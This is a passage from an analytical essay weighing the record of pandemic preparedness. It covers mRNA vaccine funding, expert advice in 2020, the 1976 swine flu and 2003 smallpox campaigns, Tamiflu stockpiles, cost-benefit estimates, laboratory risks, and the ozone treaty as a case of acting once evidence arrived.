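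Rose and colleagues compare the index to a fire inspection, where the inspector can check the alarms and the evacuation plan but can't know whether people will leave when the alarm sounds. This is a fair defence of the index as a list of what countries have, but it also means that a high score was never a good reason to expect a low death toll.

### Where the vaccines came from

The vaccines make a better case for early work, because historians can trace what each piece of research contributed. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making one protein from a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, identify four essential advances:

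- **Usable mRNA.** The immune system normally reacts to foreign mRNA with inflammation. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania modified mRNA so that it largely avoided this reaction.
- **A way into cells.** MRNA breaks down easily, so it needs a coating of fatty particles. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in British Columbia developed these with substantial funding from the Canadian government.
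- **The right target.** A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter cells, and the protein changes shape as it does so. Vaccines work better if they copy the earlier shape. Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection whose first vaccine had failed in 1966. They identified the early shape of the RSV protein in 2013 and that of a human coronavirus spike in 2016.
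- **Experience with people.** The German company CureVac began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, in 2013.

By the end of 2019, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna were working on a MERS vaccine that targeted the virus's spike protein. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and the scientists chose a vaccine sequence two days later, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. The first batch was ready 42 days later. On 16 March, a volunteer in Seattle received the first dose in a trial of 45 people. NIH (2020) credited the earlier research on SARS and MERS with giving the scientists a head start.

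The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations had launched in 2017, paid to make the doses for that trial. CEPI had hoped to get from a virus's genetic sequence to a clinical trial in 16 weeks (CEPI, 2020), and this time it took just over nine. By then CEPI had raised more than $750 million and committed over $456 million to vaccines and the technologies behind them.

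But CEPI announced its partnership with Moderna only on 23 January 2020, ten days after the scientists had settled on the sequence. Its earlier coronavirus funding had gone to other groups. It had promised up to $56 million to Inovio for vaccines against MERS and Lassa fever, and up to $10.6 million to the University of Queensland for a method of holding viral proteins in shape. Neither group's COVID-19 vaccine won approval in the United States or Europe. This doesn't prove bad judgement, since a fund that backs several technologies should expect some to fail. Still, CEPI provided Moderna with money quickly rather than years of preparation. NIH or Moderna could probably have paid for a 45-person trial without CEPI, perhaps after a short delay.

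### Who paid, and why

Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent $337 million between 1985 and 2019 on research directly related to the mRNA vaccines. From January 2020 to March 2022 it spent another $31.6 billion, including $29.2 billion to buy doses and $2.2 billion for clinical trials. About 1% of the total therefore came before the outbreak. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement.

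| Who paid before 2020 | Amount | Main purpose | Owed to pandemic preparedness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $116 million | Basic research and early trials | In part |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | $148 million | Moderna's Zika vaccine | Largely |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | Vaccines to protect troops from infectious diseases | In part |

The advocates can most clearly take credit for BARDA's funding, because Congress created the agency in 2006 after the alarm over bird flu. The Department of Defense's research agency began investing in this kind of vaccine in 2011, mainly to protect soldiers. Calling such work "pandemic preparedness" can exaggerate what the advocates achieved. *Reforming the innovation system to deliver affordable medicines* points out that people used to call it military or biosecurity research, and the newer name became common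 after COVID-19.

Much of the remaining work had other aims. The founders of the German company BioNTech, which developed the other main mRNA vaccine with Pfizer, had previously started a company to make antibody drugs for cancer. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, neither BioNTech nor Moderna had a product on the market before COVID-19, and investors covered their losses for about ten years. BioNTech raised $270 million in one funding round in 2018, four-fifths of what Lalani and colleagues found the US government had spent directly in 35 years. Research on HIV vaccines also helped, though about $15 billion spent on it had not produced a vaccine that worked.

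Pandemic advocacy therefore deserves a good deal of credit for BARDA and some for the coronavirus research, but little for the mRNA chemistry, the fatty particles or the private investment. Without the advocates, an mRNA vaccine would probably still have arrived, but it might have come later or been less effective.

The public research would have been worth its cost even if it had helped only a little. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that all COVID-19 vaccines together prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. If the early American research accounted for only 1% of that, by making vaccines available sooner or more effective, it would have saved 200,000 lives at about $1,700 each. Lalani and colleagues also found $5.9 billion of NIH grants indirectly connected to the vaccines. Including these grants would raise the cost to about $31,000 per life, still far less than the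 US government is usually willing to pay to prevent a death.

The calculation leaves out private and foreign money, and it counts only a line of research that succeeded, though nobody in 2010 could have funded only the parts that would succeed. The early research also depended on the billions spent later. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed much of the financial risk for the companies and sped up development. If the virus had been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, the same money might have produced nothing useful.

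RNA vaccine research remains politically vulnerable despite its success. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) report in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that American funding for RNA vaccines is under growing scrutiny. They say this scrutiny could threaten decades of progress.

### What the experts advised in early 2020

Journalists often quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the spring of 2020, so its advice could reach far more people than its reports had. Some effective altruists, whose movement had helped fund the centre, later criticised that advice.

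Much of the criticism concerned a lecture by Amesh Adalja, one of the centre's experts, which went online on 28 February. According to a viewer's summary, he said that no country could contain the virus and that governments should not try to do so with quarantines. He also thought it would be excessive for healthy people to wear masks. Taiwan and New Zealand soon showed that containment was possible.

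A researcher who had advised donors on COVID-19 added that the centre's experts recommended against homemade masks in early March but reversed their position by the end of the month. As late as 6 March, the researcher said, they were not discouraging planned travel. By then, many people with no medical credentials had already decided to wear masks and avoid crowds, and it took a volunteer campaign to change the official advice.

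Some of this is hindsight. In February, few people in London or New York would have thought a mask necessary, and the WHO and the CDC were discouraging masks. Western epidemiologists commonly said their countries could not copy what Asian countries were doing. In a February interview, 80,000 Hours and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute foresaw the need for social distancing but argued against most travel bans.

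The centre's experts also differed in their advice. A former Open Philanthropy employee recalled that Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, had called in January for an all-out effort to make protective equipment. The employee had worked on biological risks when Open Philanthropy first funded the centre, and admitted to some bias. People have also wrongly credited the centre with a widely used map of cases that a different group at Johns Hopkins made.

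One defender argued that the centre should be compared with other organisations that influenced policy. It could have made bad mistakes in February and still have done far better than the alternatives. The defender knew many of the centre's staff, but this is the right comparison for judging counterfactual impact. If a reporter had not called Johns Hopkins, another epidemiologist would probably have said much the same about masks.

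The defence also limits the credit the centre can claim. If its advice matched everyone else's, it did little harm but also added little, and donors had paid for people with more foresight than most. On borders, the centre's experts repeated the mistake advocates had made before the pandemic. Nobody seems to have compared the centre's statements systematically with those of its peers, so there is no good evidence that it did better or worse.

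### Which investments made a difference?

The table gives a rough judgement of the counterfactual impact of each main investment.

| Investment | Verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on coronavirus spikes | Paid off | Scientists would have needed longer to choose a target |
| BARDA's support for Moderna | Probably paid off | Moderna would have had less experience of making vaccines |
| CEPI's earlier coronavirus grants | Mostly failed for COVID-19 | The main vaccines would have arrived at about the same time |
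| Britain's influenza plan | Failed | Little would have changed, since officials dropped it |
| Exercises | Mostly failed | Officials would have had fewer warnings, most of which they ignored |
| General preparedness, as the index measures it | Cannot be judged | Some countries might have lost more people, but wealth and good government explain much of the pattern |
| The Johns Hopkins centre's advice | Cannot be judged | Other experts would probably have given similar advice |

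The research did better than the plans partly because it depended less on politicians. Once scientists knew the right shape for the spike, any company could use that knowledge to make a vaccine. A plan or an exercise helped only if ministers paid attention, found the money and kept working on the problem for years. Some preparation may also have stopped outbreaks that nobody remembers (the preparedness paradox), and none of these studies could detect that.

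The successful research on spikes came before COVID-19, but it addressed known coronaviruses rather than a speculative risk. SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003, and MERS had been killing people since 2012. The results proved useful against the closely related virus that causes COVID-19.

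## Did pandemic preparedness distort priorities or create new dangers?

The research behind the COVID-19 vaccines repaid its cost many times over, but other preparedness programmes wasted money or hurt people. Critics also argue that some research meant to prevent a pandemic could start one. Some of these harms are hard to avoid in early work, because preparing for events that may never come will sometimes waste money. Others followed from particular decisions that officials could have avoided while still preparing for the same danger.

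### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits, though investigators found no cases outside the base. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that officials had to decide quickly. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have halted production for months.

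David Sencer, then director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the official advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it rather than give it out. President Gerald Ford chose to vaccinate everyone, on a budget of $137 million.

The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. But doctors began to see Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives an excess of about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies about 450 cases. Between 3% and 10% of patients die, so the vaccine may have caused roughly 14 to 45 deaths. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and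 a new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

Sencer and his co-author argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They were defending their own work, but a rough calculation supports them up to a point. The CDC estimates that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 116,000 and 100,000 Americans, more than twice the toll Lederberg's committee gave. The 1976 campaign reached about a fifth of the population. If the vaccine had halved the risk of death, it would have saved about 10,000 lives in a similar pandemic. Even with a 0.5% chance of such a pandemic, the expected number of lives saved would have been slightly more than 45 deaths from side effects.

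That calculation compares vaccination with doing nothing. Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept some of the protection without putting anyone at risk while the virus was absent. But if the virus had reappeared, vaccinating the whole country at the campaign's pace would have taken nearly a year. Officials could have compromised by vaccinating the most vulnerable people first and setting a date to stop if the virus did not reappear. Instead, they vaccinated more than 40 million people by December without finding any sign that the virus was spreading. Sencer and Millar themselves concluded that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has adopted it as his own.

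Most of the harm therefore came from the decision to vaccinate so many people before the virus spread, and making the vaccine early did not require that decision. Health agencies learned from the episode. In 2009 they watched more closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome when they introduced new pandemic vaccines, according to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*.

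### Vaccinating hospital workers against smallpox

The American smallpox vaccination programme of 2003 guarded against a disease that had been eradicated by 1980. After the attacks of 2001, officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might release stored virus. PBS (2003) reported that the government planned to vaccinate 500,000 military personnel and 500,000 health and emergency workers. Later phases would have offered the vaccine to up to 10 million emergency workers, and then to members of the public who insisted on it.

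The armed forces nearly reached their smallpox vaccination target by August 2003. Fewer than 40,000 civilians had accepted the vaccine by the end of 2004, less than 8% of the first target, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. Health workers knew the vaccine had risks, while President Bush repeatedly said that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Officials never fully explained why they considered vaccination urgent.

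The risks of smallpox vaccination were real but small. *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization* reports 5.5 cases of heart inflammation per 10,000 among 37,901 vaccinated civilians, or about 21 cases, none fatal. Doctors also reported seven heart attacks after vaccination, three of them fatal. These may have been coincidences, since *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) found no rise in cardiac deaths after the city vaccinated more than six million people.

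Whether the shortfall mattered depends on the target. The government's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people, and by that standard the programme vaccinated twice as many as necessary. They later raised the figure to 500,000, based on what their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation of about 100 workers at each of 5,100 hospitals. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Smallpox Vaccination Program* reports that as the numbers fell behind, CDC officials said the programme was "not about a number" but about becoming prepared. This was a sensible aim, but the Institute's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) complained that nobody had measured whether the country had achieved it.

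A smaller programme was available from the start. Relias Media's *RAND study* describes an estimate that vaccinating nearly all 10 million American health workers would kill about 25 people, while vaccinating 60% of the population would kill about 500. The researchers thought vaccinating health workers was prudent, but that vaccinating the wider population was too dangerous unless a major attack was likely. The government already had a vaccine stockpile, which could protect people after an attack without exposing anyone to side effects beforehand.

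### Was Tamiflu worth storing?

Antiviral drugs seemed a safer investment because they can be stored until people need them. After the bird flu alarm of 2005, governments bought large stocks of oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. The United States spent more than a billion dollars on antivirals, and Britain spent more than £400 million on Tamiflu alone.

After the 2009 pandemic, reviewers working for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, tried to check the claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications. Roche had left many of its trials of the drug unpublished, and the reviewers spent years obtaining the full reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made some people sick. They found no good evidence that it kept patients out of hospital.

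Defenders of the stockpiles replied that most of the trials involved fairly healthy people with ordinary flu, so they provided little evidence about deaths in a severe pandemic. Studies of patients hospitalized in 2009 found fewer deaths among those who took such drugs. But doctors decided who received treatment, so the treated patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

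Buying some Tamiflu in 2005 was a reasonable gamble, because the feared strain was so deadly and there were few alternatives. But governments were wrong to spend so much without first insisting on seeing the unpublished trial results, which they could have reviewed at almost no expense.

### What did the money displace?

The smallpox programme provides some of the clearest evidence that biodefence displaced routine public health. Local health departments told the Institute of Medicine and other investigators that they had delayed childhood vaccinations, cancelled family planning clinics and cut work on tobacco and maternal health. One county fought a tuberculosis outbreak while budget cuts and smallpox vaccination strained its staff.

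The programme also displaced other preparedness. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local agencies said smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The figure is self-reported, and agencies that wanted more federal money had a reason to complain. Nobody seems to have measured how many people fell ill as a result. The government provided extra funds in May, but the Institute of Medicine could not tell how much they had helped.

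Any spending on a rare danger has an opportunity cost, but a narrow programme tends to have a higher one. An epidemiologist trained to investigate outbreaks can work on tuberculosis until a pandemic arrives, whereas a nurse who spends months screening colleagues for a smallpox vaccine does little for anyone's health unless somebody releases the virus.

### The REPPARE critique

Since 2024, a research group at the University of Leeds called REPPARE (Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness and Response agenda) has made the same charge on a global scale. *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies. The panel asked for at least $34 billion a year in extra public money and promised a return of 300 to one. By comparison, the world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria, which kills more than 600,000 people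 annually.

The group's best argument is against the panel's claim that outbreaks are becoming more frequent. Laboratories can now identify viruses that doctors in the 1960s would have missed. One study cited by the panel recorded more outbreaks in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa around 1980, probably mainly because North America had more laboratories to detect them. Economists who support more spending also accept that epidemics have been unusually rare in the past 20 years. The panel's claim of a rising risk is therefore poorly supported, though a constant risk can still be worth preparing for.

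REPPARE also calculates that acute epidemics killed an average of only 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, after adjusting for today's population. Extending the count to include the roughly 15 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 raises the average to about 300,000 a year. When a few extreme events cause most of the deaths, a period without one is a particularly poor guide to the risk, although stopping the count just after a catastrophe is arbitrary too.

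Another objection is that official estimates include the cost of lockdowns in the cost of the virus. COVID-19 reduced world output by more than the much deadlier 1918 influenza did, and Von Agris and colleagues attribute most of the difference to government policy. They may be partly right, but they admit that the effects of policy and the virus are difficult to separate, and frightened people would have stayed at home without orders. If lockdowns did much of the damage, governments have more reason to prepare less disruptive responses.

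The group is less convincing on vaccines. It points out that the original mRNA trials showed no reduction in deaths from all causes, but those trials recorded too few deaths to settle the question. It also points out that excess deaths rose after vaccination began, but the virus spread much more widely in 2021 than in 2020. According to the University of Leeds' *Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda (REPPARE)*, the Brownstone Institute, an American organisation known for opposing lockdowns, funded the project. That is a reason to check the group's arguments carefully, as with the preparedness index whose makers evaluated it themselves, but it doesn't refute them.

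### How much do pandemics cost?

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated the expected yearly loss from pandemic influenza at 720,000 deaths and $500 billion, about 0.6% of the world's income. Earlier studies had estimated lost income alone at only about $80 billion a year, so most of the $500 billion is the value that the three economists placed on lives. Most of it also comes from rare, severe pandemics.

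In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) included other diseases and lost schooling, and estimated losses of $712 billion a year. They relied on Marani's history of epidemics, which was corrected in 2023. With the corrected data and a count of excess deaths, a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 should occur about once in 105 years, rather than once in 59 years as in the original paper. So 1% is now a better estimate of the yearly probability than 2%.

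The economists then considered a programme to build spare vaccine factories before the next pandemic. Their main assumptions were:

- **Cost.** Governments spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year on upkeep, and recover part of this by renting out the factories.
- **Speed.** The world can vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than it otherwise would.
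- **Pandemic.** The factories are for the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19, which has a probability of about 1.5% a year.
- **Vaccine.** There is a 20% chance that no vaccine works. Vaccination can prevent at most half of the harm, because other measures may prevent some of it and some people will refuse.
- **Values.** Each death counts as a loss of $1.3 million, and future gains and costs shrink by 4% for each year of delay.

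Compared with waiting for a pandemic before building the factories, the programme produces $539 billion in extra benefits and $35 billion in extra costs, so the expected gain is

$539 billion − $35 billion = $504 billion

That is a return of about 15 to one, which is excellent but far below the 300 to one that the G20 panel promised for its wider programme.

The same model can show how much REPPARE's objections matter. Reducing the value of a life from $1.3 million to $1 million lowers the gain by $105 billion, so prevented deaths must account for about $455 billion of the benefits. The first row of the table is the published result. Each later row is a rough recalculation that adds one more sceptical assumption.

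| Assumption added | Extra benefits | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| None (published result) | $539 billion | $35 billion |
| Each death counts for a quarter as much, because most victims are old | $198 billion | $35 billion |
| Lost output and schooling don't count, because policy caused them | $114 billion | $35 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $71 billion | $43 billion |
| Vaccination can prevent at most 30% of the harm | $42 billion | $43 billion |

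The costs rise in the fourth row because governments would probably have to maintain the factories for longer before using them. The gain disappears only if someone accepts all four objections, and ignoring every economic loss is an extreme assumption. The programme therefore looks worthwhile even to a fairly determined sceptic, provided that the factories work when governments need them, which is not guaranteed. During COVID-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions failed to deliver vaccine under a reserve contract because of contamination at its plant.

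A programme can be worth more than it costs and still not be the best use of the money. If a life is valued at $1.3 million, $455 billion is equivalent to about 350,000 lives, with lives saved in the distant future counting for less. The extra cost is then about $100,000 per life. Rich countries routinely pay more than that to prevent a death at home. But GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities can save a life for around $5,000, so a donor or aid agency that moved money from bed nets to spare vaccine factories would probably save fewer people.

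This is the strongest form of REPPARE's complaint, because the World Bank and the WHO wanted about $10.5 billion a year in new foreign aid for pandemic work. But poor countries also have the most to lose from a pandemic. Fan and colleagues expected only 28,000 of the 720,000 yearly deaths to occur in high-income countries, and they put the yearly loss in lower-middle-income countries at 1.6% of national income. The G20 panel wanted countries to spend up to 0.2% of their output on preparedness. In lower-middle-income countries, that spending would pay for itself if it prevented an eighth of the yearly loss.

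### Can research start the pandemic it is meant to prevent?

A laboratory accident could kill millions of people, which is a much worse outcome than wasting money on a disappointing stockpile. The sharpest dispute is over research that makes pathogens more transmissible, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had produced a form of bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Supporters hoped such work would show which natural strains to watch and help vaccine makers prepare. Critics thought the research created a danger that might never have arisen in nature.

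Giving What We Can's *Improving biosecurity and pandemic preparedness* cites an estimate by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre. They used past accidents to estimate a 0.2% chance per year of an accidental release from each laboratory of the relevant type. They calculated that one laboratory working for a year on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. The upper figure is 700 times the lower one, but few experiments could justify even 2,000 expected deaths.

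Fouchier replied that his laboratory had extra safeguards, so the general accident record greatly overstated its risk. Better safeguards should lower the estimated risk, but, as with particle accelerators, a very low estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It soon exempted some projects, including work on MERS that officials considered important for public health. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of the risks and benefits of such proposals. The debate continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

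Only some kinds of preparedness carry this danger. Mask stockpiles, spare factories and better hospitals can't release a new virus, and someone can support them while opposing experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Inglesby, whose centre was among the leading advocates of pandemic preparedness, was also a prominent critic of the riskiest experiments.

Pandemic preparedness may have indirectly caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. The strain that spread around the world that year was almost identical to strains from about 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Some have suggested that the Fort Dix outbreak indirectly led to the pandemic by reviving interest in vaccines against that type of influenza, but nobody has proved it.

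The public evidence does not settle whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals or escaped during research. Even a research accident would not prove that scientists had made the virus more transmissible, because people can also become infected while collecting or studying natural viruses. If research meant to prevent pandemics caused this one, the harm would far outweigh the cost of every failed programme described above.

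### Insiders and warnings

Biodefence also gives more people access to dangerous microbes. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The scientist, who had helped to develop anthrax vaccines, killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

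If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect Americans from anthrax supplied both the material and the expertise for an attack. The letters helped justify a large expansion of biodefence, which gave more people access to such material. Laboratories can reduce this risk by keeping fewer samples and supervising the people who handle them, but any research on live pathogens carries some of it. Stockpiles and hospital planning don't carry this risk.

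Public warnings can do harm. The al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri recalled that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to produce, according to Giving What We Can. Al-Qaeda is not known to have made a usable weapon, so these warnings seem to have done little damage. Advocates can leave out technical details and avoid telling the public that an attack would be easy. But they can hardly persuade a government to pay for defences without describing the threat, and potential attackers can hear that description too.

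## Does waiting for the evidence work better?

Someone can accept that a speculative risk might be real and still prefer to wait. Governments would watch for signs of the danger, save their money until the signs appeared, and then act. Societies deal with many hazards this way, and waiting has advantages over preparing for something nobody has seen.

### The case for waiting

People who wait for evidence can prepare for the actual threat. Britain had prepared for influenza and dropped its plan when a coronavirus came instead. A real disaster also exposes problems that a simulated one may miss. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an international commission that studied how 20 countries coped with COVID-19. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number could not get vaccines. In Peru, emergency payments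 did not cover domestic workers. The commission concluded that many governments had relied on technical plans that left millions of people exposed.

Evidence also makes people more willing to cooperate. Few American health workers accepted the smallpox vaccine in 2003, when nobody had the disease, but in 1947 an outbreak of 12 cases persuaded more than six million New Yorkers to accept it within about a month. And governments that wait respond to fewer false alarms. If American officials had waited in 1976 for swine flu to spread before vaccinating people, nobody would have suffered the vaccine's side effects.

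Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would then do $100 billion of harm. Precautions now would cost $2 billion and prevent all of it. If the government waits and the danger proves real, it will suffer $5 billion of harm before it can act and spend $4 billion on a rushed response. The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × ($5 billion + $4 billion) = $0.9 billion

which is less than half the cost of acting now. But this assumes that the government will certainly act once it has the evidence. If there is a one-in-five chance that it won't, the expected cost becomes

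0.1 × (0.8 × $9 billion + 0.2 × $100 billion) = $2.7 billion

With these figures, waiting is cheaper only if the chance that governments will act on the evidence is above about 88%.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is the most encouraging example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any such loss, although chemists could test the individual reactions in a laboratory.

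Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Congress told NASA to monitor the upper atmosphere. Most other countries did little, and for a while falling estimates of the damage seemed to support that choice. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%.

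In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The station had kept records since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, so the discovery depended heavily on general-purpose monitoring. A NASA satellite had detected the same loss, but its software had flagged the lowest readings as probable errors. No model had predicted a hole over Antarctica, because the models left out reactions that take place on the icy clouds there.

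Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the discovery, and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They could move quickly because they had already signed the Vienna Convention, two months before the British scientists published. The convention gave them a framework for negotiating limits on CFCs but set none itself. Only a few companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, had reason to think it could develop substitutes.

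Even so, governments signed the protocol while scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the hole. About two weeks later, an aircraft expedition reported strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. The protocol required regular scientific reviews, and by 1992 governments had used them to agree on an almost complete phase-out.

The delay between theory and treaty did some lasting damage. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around 2066. But ozone loss was gradual enough for the treaty to prevent most of it. NASA researchers later calculated that, without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

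### American promises after COVID-19

COVID-19 provided much stronger evidence of danger than the ozone hole over Antarctica had. In September 2021 the American government proposed spending $65.3 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call* (2021), the president's science adviser, Eric Lander, said that a worse pandemic might come within a decade and compared the plan to the Apollo programme. He also cited an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly 245 times the price of the plan.

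In Congress, the first version of the Build Back Better bill, a broad spending package, contained $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). According to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, negotiators cut this to roughly $10 billion, of which $7 billion was for public health more broadly. The bill then died in the Senate.

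In March 2022 the administration asked for even more, $88.2 billion over five years. The plan in the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) included $40 billion for vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment, and a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Congress did not provide the money. That December it passed a law that created a pandemic office and strengthened data collection, but Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported that the law had no major new funding for preparedness. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, worried that people would think Congress had "checked that box".

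A March 2024 spending package gave BARDA, the agency that had supported Moderna, an extra $65 million. It added $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for medical supply chains, but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money, according to Axios (2024). The three increases totaled about half a percent of what the 2022 request would have provided in a year.

In August 2025 the next administration began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. A House bill for 2026 proposed cutting the CDC's budget by about $1.7 billion, to $7.4 billion, although NACCHO, which represents local health departments, noted that the bill left the main emergency preparedness grants unchanged. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm complains that the US never held a bipartisan inquiry like the one after the attacks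 of 11 September 2001. He fears that disrupted research funding will leave the country less prepared than it was a few years ago.

Congress may have had good reasons to reject some of these requests. In 2022 Republicans argued that earlier bills had already provided billions. But the spare vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues proposed would have cost less to build than the amount requested in 2022, and they looked worthwhile even on fairly sceptical assumptions.

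### A treaty that nobody can sign

International negotiations have also been slow. The World Health Organization says its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. No country can sign it until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens, under which countries that provided samples and genetic data would receive a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. Talks stalled because developing countries could not agree with the United States and some rich European countries, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

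Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 governments were still discussing which microbes the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegates saw no reason to rush. The United States had left the WHO that January.

World leaders were supposed to approve a declaration on pandemics at the United Nations on 25 September 2026. In a July draft, the United Nations (2026) described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". But the meeting ended without agreement, according to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026). The United States objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to references to the annex, while the European Union wanted more accountability for how countries spent the money. On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the non-binding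 declaration by 153 votes to three, with the United States voting against.

Governments have since reaffirmed that they aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

The evidence about ozone pointed to an obvious remedy, which was to stop making CFCs. But a disaster can prove that a danger is real without making it clear how to respond. Even after COVID-19 proved that pandemics were dangerous, people still argued about masks, school closures, borders and who should get vaccines first.

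### What did improve

Some preparation did increase. In November 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund, which pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. Its third round of grants, in February 2026, gave $499.6 million to 20 projects (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Its grants total $1.4 billion for 67 projects in 128 countries, according to a factsheet from the fund (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The fund also says its grants "unlocked" another $10.1 billion from governments and international partners, but some of that money would probably have gone to health systems anyway.

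Donors had pledged nearly $3 billion to the fund by June 2026, less than $1 billion for each year it had existed. The National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Summary* (2026) records that the G20 panel called in 2021 for at least $15 billion a year in extra international money. The fund is not the only channel for such money, but the gap is very large.

On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By 2 June the fund had made available up to $220.6 million, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The response was quick, but up to $175.7 million of the money would come from existing projects, so countries would have to give up some longer-term preparation. By late September the outbreak was the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history.

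### Can people rely on warning shots?

Anyone who plans to wait for evidence is counting on a clear signal to arrive in time and persuade people to act. One such signal is a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows a larger danger is real.

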